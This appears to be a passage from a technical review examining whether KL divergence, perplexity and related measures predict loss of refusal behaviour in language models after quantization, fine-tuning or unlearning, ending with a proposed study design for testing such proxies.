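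Researchers have tested KL divergence as a substitute for other measures mainly on compressed models, which are also meant to stay close to an original. The practice goes back at least to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024). Up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong after quantization, but the switches in the two directions cancelled out, so benchmark accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points. KL divergence closely tracked the number of switches, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU, and the paper therefore recommended reporting both. It counted correct answers and did not test safety.

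A count of changed answers doesn't say whether the changes were for the worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separated the two with a simple identity. If a compressed model differs from the original on $V$ of $N$ prompts, and a fraction $f$ of those differences are improvements, then

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

With 50 differences in 1,000 prompts, the score is unchanged if half are improvements and falls by 4 points if only a tenth are.

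Across 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. In that range, KL divergence still tracked the number of differences (correlations of 0.94 and 0.55), but it no longer indicated whether the model had improved or declined.

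The paper defines the closest group as the models below a divergence at which the correlation stops being significant, which favours finding a weak correlation within that group. It also reports an analysis that defines the group by benchmark scores instead. The correlation would be expected to weaken somewhat in any comparison limited to models that barely differ. The weak correlation is still a practical problem, because a developer choosing a model to release will be comparing candidates from the closest group.

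Changes in refusals can be more one-sided than changes in benchmark answers, which helps KL predict them. The aligned Qwen model refused 98% of the prompts on physical safety, so at most 2% could switch from compliance to refusal, and nearly every substantial change must be a loss. It refused only 32% of the prompts on privacy, where changes could easily go either way. KL may therefore predict lost refusals better on subjects where the aligned model almost always refuses, provided that rewording doesn't account for most of the divergence.

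### Safety tests after compression and fine-tuning

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured safety directly, but compared it with text quality rather than divergence. It examined 51 combinations of a model and a quantization format. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality limit. The worst case was a quantized version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68.

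*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* doesn't list KL divergence among its measures, but it includes a related one. On 17 of the models, Kadadekar measured the change in first-token entropy, which describes how spread out the probabilities are. This change did not distinguish the dangerous models from the others. That is weak evidence against KL, because a model that swaps the probabilities of "I" and "Sure" keeps the same entropy, but if those probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, the KL divergence would be about 2.5 nats.

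Another of Kadadekar's results is more encouraging for first-token comparisons. Models that lost more refusals also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. A screen based on such changes flagged all ten dangerous combinations and cleared about half of the compressed models. A first-token divergence would register many of the same changes. But Kadadekar chose the screen's weights and cut-off using the same models he tested it on. He also checked it by leaving out one combination at a time, but other versions of the same model remained in the data.

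Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text, can also fail to show a loss of safety behaviour. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to normal at precision levels where most of the tested models had already lost their safety behaviour. The choice of text probably explains this, because encyclopedia articles contain no harmful requests.

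For fine-tuning, the closest thing to a direct test comes from Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues. They trained models to respond safely in various styles, continued training on harmless data, and then measured how many replies to harmful prompts were harmful. As a possible predictor, they used the perplexity of the safety-trained model's replies under the original model. If $Q$ is the safety-trained model and $P$ the original, the average negative log-probability of such a reply is

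$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\ln P(y)=H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the replies. The predictor therefore combines reverse KL with the variety of the replies, averaged over tokens.

The paper reports that lower perplexity generally went with better retention. Its main table covers nine training styles for each of three combinations of model and dataset. Calculated from that table, the rank correlations between perplexity and the later share of harmful replies are 0.47, 0.53 and 0.30. None is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.70 with nine models. One version of Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 2.33 and later gave harmful replies 74% of the time, while another had a higher perplexity of 2.52 but gave them 59% of the time. The tendency may be real, but it is too weak to show that an individual model will retain its safety behaviour.

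*SafeCOMM* (2025) measures KL divergence on harmful prompts after fine-tuning models on telecommunications data. It compares the fine-tuned models with base models that never had safety training, so a small divergence suggests that safety behaviour has been lost. Each of the three fine-tuned models differed clearly from its base model in the first few tokens, then quickly converged towards it. This is consistent with shallow safety training, but three models are far too few to establish that KL divergence predicts how many refusals a model has lost.

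### What a test on unlearned models would need

None of these studies compares KL divergence with lost refusals across a set of unlearned models. The closest evidence is a single set of curves from Mushtaq and colleagues. Dorna and colleagues showed how to test an unlearning measure systematically, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extended their approach to models that handle images as well as text. However, both concern whether a measure detects forgotten knowledge. Existing models and test sets are enough to run the same kind of study for safety behaviour.

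A study of whether a small divergence shows that safety behaviour is retained would have to include several unlearning methods, since methods differ greatly in the damage they do. In Sweeney's experiments, NPO weakened refusals much less than gradient ascent did. RMU hardly affected refusals, but it also barely removed the private facts. If all the models in a study came from NPO, a strong correlation between divergence and loss of safety behaviour might reflect only how long each model had trained.

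A reasonable design would use four safety-trained models, five target concepts, six methods and three random seeds, giving 360 training runs. At least one model should be a reasoning model, because whether it refuses may not be settled until late in the reply. Saving eight checkpoints per run, most of them early, would provide many examples with small divergences, where it is hardest to tell whether safety behaviour is retained. The study should also include runs with retain sets, because retain sets can change how much of the divergence comes from rewording and how much from lost refusals.

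At each checkpoint, researchers would compute the candidate proxies separately for every non-target concept:

- forward KL, reverse KL and total variation at the first token
- the same divergences over replies sampled from the aligned model
- the highest values on individual prompts, as well as the average
- the change in the log-probability of refusing relative to complying, which, unlike a divergence, has a sign

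The researchers would then measure refusals on different prompts about the same concepts. Judges would sort replies into refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and gibberish, and people would check a sample. The researchers would also record refusals of harmless prompts and repeat the tests with greedy decoding. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* excludes models that have lost too much general ability before it compares measures. A similar filter would help here, because ruined models are easy to detect and including many of them would make every proxy look good.

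The prediction should be tested on a method that played no part in choosing the proxy or its threshold, and then on a new concept and a new model. Splitting the checkpoints at random would not be enough, because two checkpoints from the same run are nearly identical. Felicio's tests on computer code show why new conditions matter, since three predictions about KL that had seemed reasonable from earlier texts each failed for at least half of the eight models.

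A developer wants to know how often a model below the threshold has lost a meaningful number of refusals, for instance more than 5 points on any concept, so a correlation would also be the wrong measure of success. Kadadekar's screen caught all ten dangerous cases, but with so few, its true catch rate could be as low as 72%. To be 95% confident of missing fewer than one damaged model in twenty, a proxy would have to catch 59 out of 59 damaged models, and these should come from separate training runs.

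A first-token comparison would also have to improve on a short refusal test. With 100 prompts and a refusal rate of 90%, a refusal test has a standard error of 3 points and requires no theory about divergences. The first-token comparison takes less computing per prompt, so it would be most useful for checks during training and for thousands of prompts on subjects nobody thought to include in the refusal test. Even then, it may be best used to choose which prompts and checkpoints to run the refusal test on.
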